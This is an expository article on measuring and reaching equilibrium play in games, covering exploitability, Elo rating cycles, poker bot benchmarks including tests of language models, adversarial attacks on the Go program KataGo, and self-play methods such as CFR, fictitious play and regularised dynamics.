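*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never takes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in equilibrium play but that the player takes too often or too rarely. The paper points out that rock-paper-scissors has no expected-value mistakes, so every player has the same expected result against an equilibrium opponent.

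An error can also hurt an agent's results against one equilibrium strategy but not another, as calling opening bets with the jack does in Kuhn poker.

### Cycles in a pool of opponents

Testing an agent against many opponents instead of one helps if some of them happen to attack its weaknesses. The results then have to be combined into a score, which is misleading when agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

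A common way to combine them is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player $i$ has a number $r_i$, chosen so that the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

fits the results as well as possible. The formula places all players on one line, and a cycle cannot fit on a line. The invented win rates below show what happens. The ratings are the best fit if every pair plays the same number of games.

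| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% | 60% | +47 |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 40% | −47 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% | 0 |

A has the best average and the highest rating. But the ratings are wrong about the favourite in two of the three pairings. They predict that A will beat C in 57% of games and that C will beat B in 57%, but the actual figure is 40% in both cases.

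The ranking also depends on how many opponents of each type take part. If three copies of C join the pool, A's average falls to 48% and B's rises to 52%, so B moves from last to first even though no agent has changed how it plays.

One remedy is to treat the results table as a small zero-sum game in which each side picks a player to represent it. In this example, the game's equilibrium picks A and B with probability 1/5 each and C with probability 3/5. Each player's score is its average result against this mixture. All three score 50%, which is reasonable because they beat each other in a cycle. Adding copies of a player doesn't change the scores, because four identical Cs would share the 3/5 between them.

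But this averaging still depends on which agents are in the pool. Without C, the equilibrium of the table is A alone, and A looks unbeatable. In a pool containing only a rock player and a paper player, the paper player wins despite having an exploitability of 1. Rudolph and colleagues describe the same limit in double oracle, where members of the pool cannot exploit the mixture at each round but other strategies may. Double oracle addresses this by adding new best responses, but a tournament was supposed to avoid computing those.

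Ratings do work when skill runs close to a single scale. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, introduced one program for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, and rated it in a Go tournament. One version of AlphaZero came out 905 points ahead of it, which by the formula means that Student of Games should win about 0.5% of their games. It won 2 out of 400. (The ratings were fitted to the tournament's games, so the agreement is less impressive than a true prediction would be.)

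### Close matches between exploitable poker programs

The competition version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any number of their chips, has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of that size, and for years researchers ranked programs only by having them play each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to look for weaknesses that those matches had not revealed, and it takes little computation.

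Local best response plays ordinary hands against a program whose policy it can query. It uses Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions to update the probability of each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program might hold. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again. Because local best response plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

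In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, none of the top three programs beat another by as much as 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three, along with two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. They found all four more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They did not test the competition's winner, but expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its randomised policy to save disk space.

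Slumbot, which came second that year, shows the gap between match results and exploitability most clearly. It lost to the winner by about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but it loses 522 to a version of local best response that only folds or calls. Schmid and colleagues later reported that Student of Games beat a newer Slumbot by just 7 thousandths per hand, so the two programs look nearly equal from their match. But Student of Games won 434 per hand against the same version of local best response.

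Beating local best response is much weaker evidence about whether an agent can be exploited than losing to it. For example, the fold-or-call tester only breaks even against a player who calls every bet whatever its cards, because neither of them ever raises. A true best response would wait until all the cards were out and then bet everything whenever it was the favourite, which would win about 50 big blinds per hand with the competition's stacks of 200. So the 434 figure rules out one simple way of exploiting Student of Games, but others might still work.

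### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues, who work for a company that sells poker training software, released a public test in March 2026 that scores agents by matches. Each agent plays two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. One of the complaints Rudolph and colleagues make about match results is that research groups can't compare their numbers because they choose different opponents. Using the same opponent for every agent addresses that complaint.

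GTO Wizard AI became the standard opponent by beating Slumbot in 2022 by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. (The benchmark reports this as 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands.) Provost and colleagues say a strong professional typically wins about 50 thousandths per hand.

Luck can outweigh such margins, so the benchmark uses AIVAT, a method that Neil Burch and colleagues devised in 2016. AIVAT averages each result over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, then subtracts estimates of how much the deal and its random choices of action helped the agent. These corrections average zero in the long run, so they don't favour either side. They cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

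Over 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting won 290 thousandths per hand in actual chips, but adjusting for luck turns this into a loss of 178. Averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces the win to 55. Subtracting 96 for lucky cards and 138 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4 gives the loss.

GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost the least of the models tested, at 160 thousandths per hand. GPT-4, a much older model, lost 1,362, and a player that folded whenever it could lost 646. The top five results, from GPT-5.3 down to Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 223, are too close to rank because the gap of 62 between first and fifth is about the size of its standard error.

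A loss in this benchmark gives a lower bound on the losing agent's exploitability, allowing for sampling error, because a best-responding opponent would win at least as much as GTO Wizard AI does. GPT-5.3 is therefore exploitable for roughly 160 thousandths per hand or more, but the match doesn't show how much more. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark evaluates only expected-value mistakes because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents.

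Provost and colleagues looked for frequency mistakes by inspecting the models' choices directly. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could tell that a reraise meant a very strong hand. The models also mixed between actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, which seems likely, but they did not measure exploitability. A future model that stopped making expected-value mistakes but kept its predictable habits would break even in this benchmark.

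Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero, but the test they report is its large win over Slumbot, which is an exploitable program. An agent can win such a match and still be highly exploitable itself.

### Adversaries against Go programs

In Go, both players see the whole board, so an agent doesn't need to randomise and can't be exploited through how often it chooses each move. Match results can still mislead, because a match tests an agent only in the positions that come up.

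Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary entirely on games against frozen copies of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. To give the adversary a chance to learn, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

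Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. They then blocked early passes with a hand-written rule and repeated the training.

The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's win rates by the number of positions KataGo examined per move.

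| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary's win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1 and the adversary played each colour half of the time. On this scale, a program that lost every game would have an exploitability of 1.

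The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This cycle was a surprise because Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that in real games such as Go, cycles become rarer as players improve. If so, ratings among top programs ought to be trustworthy. Wang and colleagues' cycle isn't a direct counterexample, since two of its three members are weak, but it shows that a highly skilled player can still lose to a weak one with the right strategy.

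KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring-shaped positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network that examined 32 positions per move. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continuing training on hand-made positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the local processing caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries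 against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | offers of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | ring-shaped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring-shaped group, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% |
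| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring-shaped group, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring-shaped group, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more computing, but none removed the weakness. The drop from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can defeat an individual adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but each defended program still lost to some new variation, including variations a human would handle as easily as the original. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

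A good record against known adversaries, like a good tournament record, therefore doesn't show whether an agent can be exploited. These win rates are for KataGo networks from 2022 to 2024, and later networks could do better or worse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a newer method, MADRID, which looks for game situations where an agent errs, without training an opponent.

### The case for match results

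Match results have real advantages, and cost is one. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost Provost and colleagues $1,915. Local best response has to ask what a program would do with each of the 1,326 hands it might hold, for every bet size under consideration. Even with a single bet size, that would multiply the bill by more than 1,300, to about $2.5 million. The true cost would be higher still, because a language model returns one action at a time and the method needs probabilities.

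Matches also work in games of any size. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the only exploitability figures available for it are lower bounds from matches against opponents trained to exploit the agent, such as Wang and colleagues' adversaries. An evaluator who can't compute a best response can still get closer to one by training the opponent more.

Another argument for matches is that they reflect the opponents an agent will actually meet. A player who folds every hand is less exploitable than the leading poker programs of 2016, but no one would choose that player for a real game. It loses its blind to almost any opponent, while the programs lost large sums only to an opponent designed to find their errors. Tournament rankings are therefore more useful than exploitability for choosing a program to enter in a tournament.

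The strength of this argument depends on whether the opponents stay the same. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Then one of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring-shaped trap himself. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the trap to beat several other leading programs.

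## Why do agents trained by self-play miss the equilibrium, and what corrects this?

**Self-play** means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. In games such as rock-paper-scissors and poker, simple forms of self-play miss the equilibrium for two reasons. Some agents always take the action with the highest estimated payoff, so they can't randomise as an equilibrium requires. Others can randomise, but each player keeps adjusting to the other's latest policy, so the two policies circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it. The main corrections are to average the policies held during training or to add a pull towards a reference policy.

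### Learners that pick a single action

Q-learning estimates the payoff of each action at each information state and updates its estimates after every game. A deep Q-network (DQN) does the same with a neural network instead of a table. Both explore by sometimes acting at random during training, but their final policies choose the action with the highest estimated payoff.

At an equilibrium, all the actions a policy mixes between have the same expected payoff, so even perfect payoff estimates don't show how often to take each one. In Kuhn poker, if the first player checks, a second player with the jack averages −1 whether it bets or checks. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate will therefore always bluff or never bluff, depending on tiny errors in the estimates, when it should bluff a third of the time. Converting the estimates into probabilities doesn't help, because the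 usual formula gives equally good actions equal probabilities, so the agent would bluff half the time.

In Kuhn poker, a first player that never randomises loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand to its worst-case opponent, so it falls short of its equilibrium payoff by at least 1/9. The fixed-action player loses this minimum of 1/6. For a deterministic second player, the smallest possible shortfall is 2/9. NashConv, the sum of the two shortfalls, is therefore at least 1/3, and exploitability is half of that, at least 1/6 or 0.167, compared with 0.458 for random play. More training can't reduce exploitability below 1/6 while both players remain deterministic.

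In 1994 Michael Littman adapted Q-learning to games where both players see the current position and move at the same time. His algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates a payoff for every pair of actions, then uses linear programming to find the equilibrium mixture for that table. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports how the two algorithms did in Littman's simplified soccer game when each played a challenger trained to beat it. Ordinary Q-learning won no games, while minimax-Q won 37.5%. The method doesn't work for poker, where the players don't know which position they are in.

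### Learners that chase each other

A policy-gradient learner directly shifts its action probabilities towards actions that earned higher rewards. It can represent any mixed strategy, but matching pennies shows why it may not find the equilibrium.

Suppose the first player wins a chip if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let the first player show heads with probability $1/2 + x$ and the second with probability $1/2 + y$. The first player's expected payoff is then $4xy$ and the second's is $-4xy$. Raising $x$ changes the first player's payoff at rate $4y$, and raising $y$ changes the second player's at rate $-4x$. If both players take a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff, and the step size $h$ absorbs the factor of 4, the updates are

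$$x' = x + hy, \qquad y' = y - hx .$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$ becomes

$$(x + hy)^2 + (y - hx)^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

because the two cross terms cancel. Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium unless they are exactly on it. With $h = 0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and over 100 steps the distance itself grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, about 1.64. Meanwhile the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

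Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. With $h = 0.01$, the learners need 1,000 steps to cover the same number of circles, and the distance grows by about 5%. In larger games the behaviour can be less regular. Rudolph and colleagues write that policy-gradient learners in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

The averages of these policies approach the equilibrium as long as the updates keep both probabilities between 0 and 1. Each update changes $y$ by $-hx$, so the average of $x$ over $T$ steps is $(y_0 - y_T)/(hT)$. Since $y$ stays between −1/2 and 1/2, this average shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The same argument works for $y$.

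For example, suppose the players start at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$ with $h = 0.1$. Exploitability in this game is $|x| + |y|$, which starts at 0.10. After 100 steps, the exploitability of the **last iterate**, meaning the policies held at the end, is 0.23, while that of the **average policy** over the run is 0.03.

Changing the learning rate during play can also stop the drift. In "win or learn fast", a 2002 method by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso, a player learns slowly while its current policy is doing better than its past average would, and quickly while it is doing worse. They proved that this turns the circles into an inward spiral when two players have two actions each and take infinitely small steps. Each orbit is a quarter of the size of the last when the fast rate is twice the slow one, according to Rawat's formula.

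### Fictitious play and NFSP

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. On iteration $t$, each player computes a best response $b_t$ to the opponent's average policy so far and adds it to its own average:

$$\bar\pi_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right)\bar\pi_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t}\, b_t .$$

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. Each then plays paper until scissors scores better against the opponent's average play, then scissors until rock scores better, and so on. The latest best response is always a single action, with an exploitability of 1, but each run of the same action makes up a smaller share of the history than the run before. The average therefore approaches 1/3 for each action. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

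In a sequential game such as poker, the theorem holds only if the average accounts for how likely each policy is to reach each information state, as in the extensive-form version Lockhart and colleagues describe.

Computing a best response is the most computationally demanding part of fictitious play. When an agent must learn it by trial and error, each iteration is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, and fictitious play may need many iterations.

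Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, runs both steps at once with two networks. One network learns an approximate best response using DQN. The other learns to imitate the first network's past behaviour, and so approximates the average policy. The agent mostly plays from the average-policy network, but with a small probability (often 0.1) it plays from the best-response network and stores its actions as examples for imitation.

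This storage rule handles the averaging problem automatically, because a best response that never reaches an information state adds no examples there and so doesn't affect the average there. But Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses and exact averages, and NFSP has neither, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that NFSP converges.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, keeps a pool of policies for each player.

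1. Work out the expected payoff for every pairing of policies in the two pools.
2. Find an equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives each player a mixture over its pool.
3. Compute a best response to each player's mixture and add it to the other player's pool.
4. Stop when neither best response earns more than the current mixtures do.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching to another policy, even one outside the pools, so the mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last adds at least one to the pools. In Kuhn poker, each pool can hold at most 64 policies.

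Double oracle may not reduce exploitability until late in the process. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with only rock, it first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, which has the same exploitability as always playing rock, 1. Double oracle then adds scissors, and the equilibrium becomes 1/3 each, with exploitability 0.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, generalise this to games too large for exact best responses. A reinforcement-learning agent trains against the opponent's current mixture, and its final policy joins the pool. Researchers estimate the payoff table from sampled games and can mix the pool in ways other than its equilibrium. But the stopping rule becomes unreliable. If training fails to find a policy that beats the mixture, the mixture may be at equilibrium, or the learner may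 have missed a weakness.

### Regret minimisation and CFR

A player's **regret** is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose two players use policies $x^1, \dots, x^T$ and $y^1, \dots, y^T$ over $T$ iterations. Their average regrets are

$$R_1 = \max_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x, y^t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x^t, y^t),$$

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x^t, y^t) - \min_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x^t, y).$$

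What the first player earned appears in both lines with opposite signs, because the game is zero-sum, so it cancels when the regrets are added. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average policies, meaning players who pick one of their $T$ policies at random before each game. The average payoff of any fixed $x$ against $y^1, \dots, y^T$ is then simply $u(x, \bar y)$, and likewise for the other seat. So

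$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_x u(x, \bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x, y) = \text{NashConv}(\bar x, \bar y).$$

The exploitability of the average policies is half the sum of the two players' average regrets. If both regrets shrink to zero, the average policies approach equilibrium, even if the players' current policies never stop changing.

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, is a simple way to shrink average regret. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much better it would have done than the action actually played. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. Suppose a player plays scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have tied, so its regret is 1, and paper would have won, so its regret is 2. The player next chooses rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. If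 it plays paper and loses to scissors, the totals become 3 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

**Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR)**, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs regret matching separately at every information state. For each information state $s$ and action $a$, it computes a counterfactual value $v(s,a)$. This is a weighted total like those in the best-response computation, except that the player's later choices follow its current policy. With $\pi^t$ as the current policy, the update on iteration $t$ is

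$$r^t(s,a) = v^t(s,a) - \sum_b \pi^t(s,b)\, v^t(s,b), \qquad R^t(s,a) = R^{t-1}(s,a) + r^t(s,a),$$

$$\pi^{t+1}(s,a) = \frac{\max(R^t(s,a),\, 0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(s,b),\, 0)},$$

with equal probabilities if no total is positive.

The fixed-action player in Kuhn poker always folds a queen when it faces a bet. Suppose its opponent bets every jack and every king after a check. Each of the two relevant deals has probability 1/6, so calling has a counterfactual value of (2 − 2)/6 = 0 and folding has (−1 − 1)/6 = −1/3. The regret for calling is 1/3, so the next policy calls every time. If the player always calls with a queen, bluffing with the jack becomes unprofitable, and the opponent's regret updates lower its bluffing rate. The calling and bluffing rates can swing back and forth while their averages approach an equilibrium. Against the equilibrium second player, the regret for calling would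 be zero, so playing only that opponent wouldn't correct the mistake.

The weights leave out the player's own probabilities so that learning continues at information states the player currently avoids. Otherwise, a first player that bets every queen would stop learning what to do after checking a queen.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information states. Each of these regrets grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations $T$, so the exploitability of the average policy is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations, and the constant is larger in games with more information states.

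CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so an action that did badly for a thousand iterations can return as soon as it does well. In ordinary CFR, such an action can take a long time to recover. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average. Rawat notes that the exploitability of CFR+ tends to fall in proportion to $1/T$ in experiments, though nobody has proved this in general.

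Deep CFR (2019) replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that learns from sampled parts of the game, and a second network learns the average policy.

### Methods that aim at the last policy

Averaging policies is inconvenient with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights doesn't generally average their policies. A researcher has to store many old networks or train another one to imitate them. Some methods instead try to make the last policy itself converge.

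Lockhart and colleagues do this with exploitability descent, in which each player takes a gradient step against its worst-case opponent instead of its current one. In matching pennies, if the first player shows heads too often, its worst-case opponent always shows tails. The update is then $x' = x - h/2$, which moves directly toward the equilibrium and overshoots by at most $h/2$. Shrinking the steps over time removes the overshoot. For a version that stores the policy as a table, they prove that the policies generated during training include approximate equilibria. However, the method needs a best response at every iteration, so it has the same computationally demanding step as fictitious play.

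Regularised methods avoid that step by pulling each player towards a reference policy. In matching pennies, a pull of strength 0.2 towards uniform play changes the updates to

$$x' = x + h(y - 0.2x), \qquad y' = y - h(x + 0.2y).$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $(1 - 0.2h)^2 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$ this is 0.9704, so the players spiral inwards, and after 100 steps their distance from equilibrium is 22% of what it was. The pull has to be strong enough for the step size, and at $h = 0.1$ a pull weaker than about 0.05 would still let the distance grow.

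The pull towards uniform play works unusually well in matching pennies because the equilibrium there is uniform. Suppose instead that the first player wins three chips if both show heads, wins one if both show tails, and loses one if they differ. In the equilibrium, both players show heads a third of the time. With the same pull (and $h$ absorbing a factor of 6), the first player settles at 37.2% heads and the second at 30.8%. Their strategies have an exploitability of 0.064 chips, compared with 0.5 for uniform play. More training wouldn't remove this error, because the updates are solving a slightly different game.

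**Magnetic mirror descent**, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the pull with a limit on how far the policy moves in each update. Rudolph and colleagues give its update as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The middle term pulls the new policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, with strength $\alpha$. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current policy $\pi_t$, and its effect weakens as the step size $\eta$ grows.

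For games written as a payoff table, Sokota and colleagues proved that with a fixed $\alpha$ and small enough steps, the last policy converges to the solution of the regularised game. To get close to the original game's equilibrium, the pull must then be weakened or the magnet moved. The evidence is experimental when the update runs separately at each information state of a sequential game. Rudolph and colleagues report that a table-based version performed about as well as CFR.

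Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind developed **regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD)**, which moves the reference policy in stages, and used it to play the board game Stratego. R-NaD adjusts the rewards to penalise players for departing from the reference, trains until the policies settle, makes the settled policies the new reference, and repeats. In the uneven version of matching pennies, pulling the policies toward the previous resting point instead of uniform play cuts the remaining distance to equilibrium to about a fifth at each stage. R-NaD's exact rate is different because it measures departures from the reference by the logarithm of a probability ratio rather than by simple distance, but the principle is the same.

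Many standard policy-gradient algorithms already include a bonus for randomness, which pulls them towards uniform play, and a limit on the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these algorithms should therefore do well if properly tuned, and test this in games with millions of information states. They note that magnetic mirror descent worked with a stronger push towards randomness than is usual in single-player problems, so earlier researchers may have set the bonus too low.

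### Learning results in Kuhn and Leduc poker

Schmid and colleagues tested three standard learning methods in self-play, each with a range of settings, as a side experiment to Student of Games, their 2021 program. One was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method. The figures below are in chips, with percentages of the score for random play.

| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
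| A2C, best settings | 0.052 (11%) | 0.078 (3%) |
| DQN | about 0.25 (55%) | about 0.9 (38%) |
| Q-learning | about 0.25 (55%) | about 1.3 (55%) |
| Information-set tree search, best settings | not tested | 0.465 (20%) |

In Kuhn poker, about two thirds of the score of Q-learning and DQN is the unavoidable 0.167 for any agent that doesn't randomise.

The tree search results show that determinism explains less of the failure in Leduc poker. The search doesn't learn from earlier games. It starts each simulation by guessing hidden cards consistent with what the player knows, and it pools its statistics by information state. Its best score, an average exploitability of 0.465 over five policies, came from a version that always takes the most visited action. Those policies are deterministic, so at least one deterministic policy in Leduc has an exploitability of 0.465 or less. DQN's score is nearly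 twice that and Q-learning's nearly three times. Some of the excess may come from learning against an opponent whose policy keeps changing, or from too little exploration.

More search helped, but it took much more computation. The best score fell from 1.738 with 10 simulations per information state to 1.094 with 100, 0.601 with 1,000 and 0.465 with 10,000. At 1,000 simulations, scores ranged from 0.601 to 1.323 depending on how much the search explored and how it chose its final action. Poor settings might be one reason why Li and colleagues got 1.5171 with the same number of simulations.

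A2C did far better than the cycling argument would suggest. Its Leduc score of 0.078 is slightly below the 0.0957 that CFR reaches after 100 iterations. One possible reason is that A2C takes very small steps, which slow any outward spiral. Another is a randomness bonus, which many A2C programs include, although Schmid and colleagues don't list one among the settings they varied. The 0.078 is also the best result from a range of settings, and a researcher who couldn't compute exploitability wouldn't know which settings to pick.

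In 2026, Reddi and colleagues ran newer methods in the same two games, giving each learner 10 million samples of self-play and repeating the training ten times. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and a parallelised Q-network (PQN), a relative of DQN. They report exploitability scores only in plots, so the comparison between methods is approximate.

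Both PPO and PQN beat random play by a fair margin in Kuhn poker, but their exploitability tended to oscillate, which the researchers attribute to cycling. PPO seems to have had no entropy bonus in these runs. If so, its updates were limited in size, but nothing pulled its policy toward random play. In matching pennies, small steps without such a pull only slow the drift away from equilibrium.

The researchers then used PPO and PQN as the best-response learners inside NFSP. Both combinations were less exploitable than PPO and PQN alone in both games, as one would expect if averaging corrects the cycling, but they still did not reach equilibrium in Leduc poker.

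Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc. Reddi and colleagues suggest that cutting short Leduc's relatively shallow game tree might magnify the network's errors. Limited training is another possible cause. The paper's main text gives 100 iterations and its appendix gives 50, with 100 sampled passes through the game per iteration. That is not much training for a network that has to learn regrets across 936 information states.

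### A fictitious-play result that contradicts the theorem

Rawat compared CFR+, CFR and fictitious play in Kuhn poker over 2,000 iterations and computed exact scores by checking all 64 deterministic plans for each player. The survey uses "exploitability" to mean the full NashConv, so the figures here are half the published ones.

| Iterations | CFR+ | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0108 | 0.0233 | 0.1618 |
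| 500 | 0.0049 | 0.0122 | 0.1657 |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0065 | 0.1662 |
| 2,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 | 0.1664 |

The exploitability of CFR+ first falls below 0.005 (0.01 in the survey's convention) after 340 iterations, and that of CFR after 930. The exploitability of fictitious play rises slightly and levels off near 0.166 (0.33), although by Robinson's theorem it should approach zero.

A footnote in the survey shows an error in how the program computes a best response. It leaves out the weights and treats all of the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the opponent has done. Incorrect averaging could also be a cause, but Rawat doesn't specify how the program averaged its policies.

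This error alone produces the plateau, as working through the rule by hand shows. A player who faces a bet while holding a queen always treats the opponent as equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Calling then seems to average 0 and folding −1, so both players' best responses always call with the queen. Once the averages reflect these calls, bluffing with a jack only loses money, so the best responses stop bluffing. After that, a second player who bets after a check must have the king, so the first player should fold its queens, but the faulty rule keeps calling with them.

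From then on, the program adds essentially the same policies to the average at every iteration. The first player checks jacks and bets kings, while the second bets only kings after a check and calls opening bets with queens and kings. The first player can bet a queen, or check and then call with it, without affecting the score. A best-responding opponent wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from either player, so exploitability is 1/6, or about 0.1667. The published scores approach 1/6, and their distance from it halves each time the number of iterations doubles, as it would if the program kept adding the same policy. Since the best responses have stopped changing, correct averaging would lead to the same plateau.

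This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program wasn't running fictitious play as Robinson analysed it. Lockhart and colleagues computed best responses correctly in four games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, and found that fictitious play, CFR and exploitability descent approached equilibrium at comparable rates.

Rawat's CFR+ figures also look doubtful. The score falls by a factor of 2.8 between 100 and 2,000 iterations, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ would give 4.5 and the $1/T$ that the survey describes as typical would give 20. Rawat attributes the fluctuations in the CFR and CFR+ scores to the average policy moving along Kuhn poker's family of equilibria, but every equilibrium in that family has an exploitability of zero, so moving along it can't change the score. Rawat's score for ordinary CFR after 100 iterations is also high, at 0.0233, nearly three times the 0.0082 that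 Li and colleagues report. Differences between versions of CFR, such as whether the two players update together or in turn, might account for some of the gap.

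## Do results in small games carry over to large ones?

Mathematical results carry over to large games because a theorem such as CFR's regret bound holds for two-player zero-sum games of any size, and one small counterexample refutes a claim about all of them. Experimental results carry over less reliably. The learning algorithm that gets closest to equilibrium in Leduc poker may do worse than others in a game with ten thousand times as many information states.

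### The objection to small benchmarks

Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) object that small and large games test different abilities. In a small game, a learner keeps returning to the same few information states, and a good score depends on learning precise action probabilities for them. Most information states in a large game never come up in training, so the learner needs to play soundly in unfamiliar situations, and its probabilities can differ somewhat from equilibrium without much harm.

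A learner that makes 10 million decisions in Leduc poker visits each of the 936 information states more than 10,000 times on average. The largest game in Rudolph and colleagues' study has 27 million information states, so the same number of decisions must leave at least 17 million unvisited. A neural network can only handle those by generalizing from similar states it has visited.

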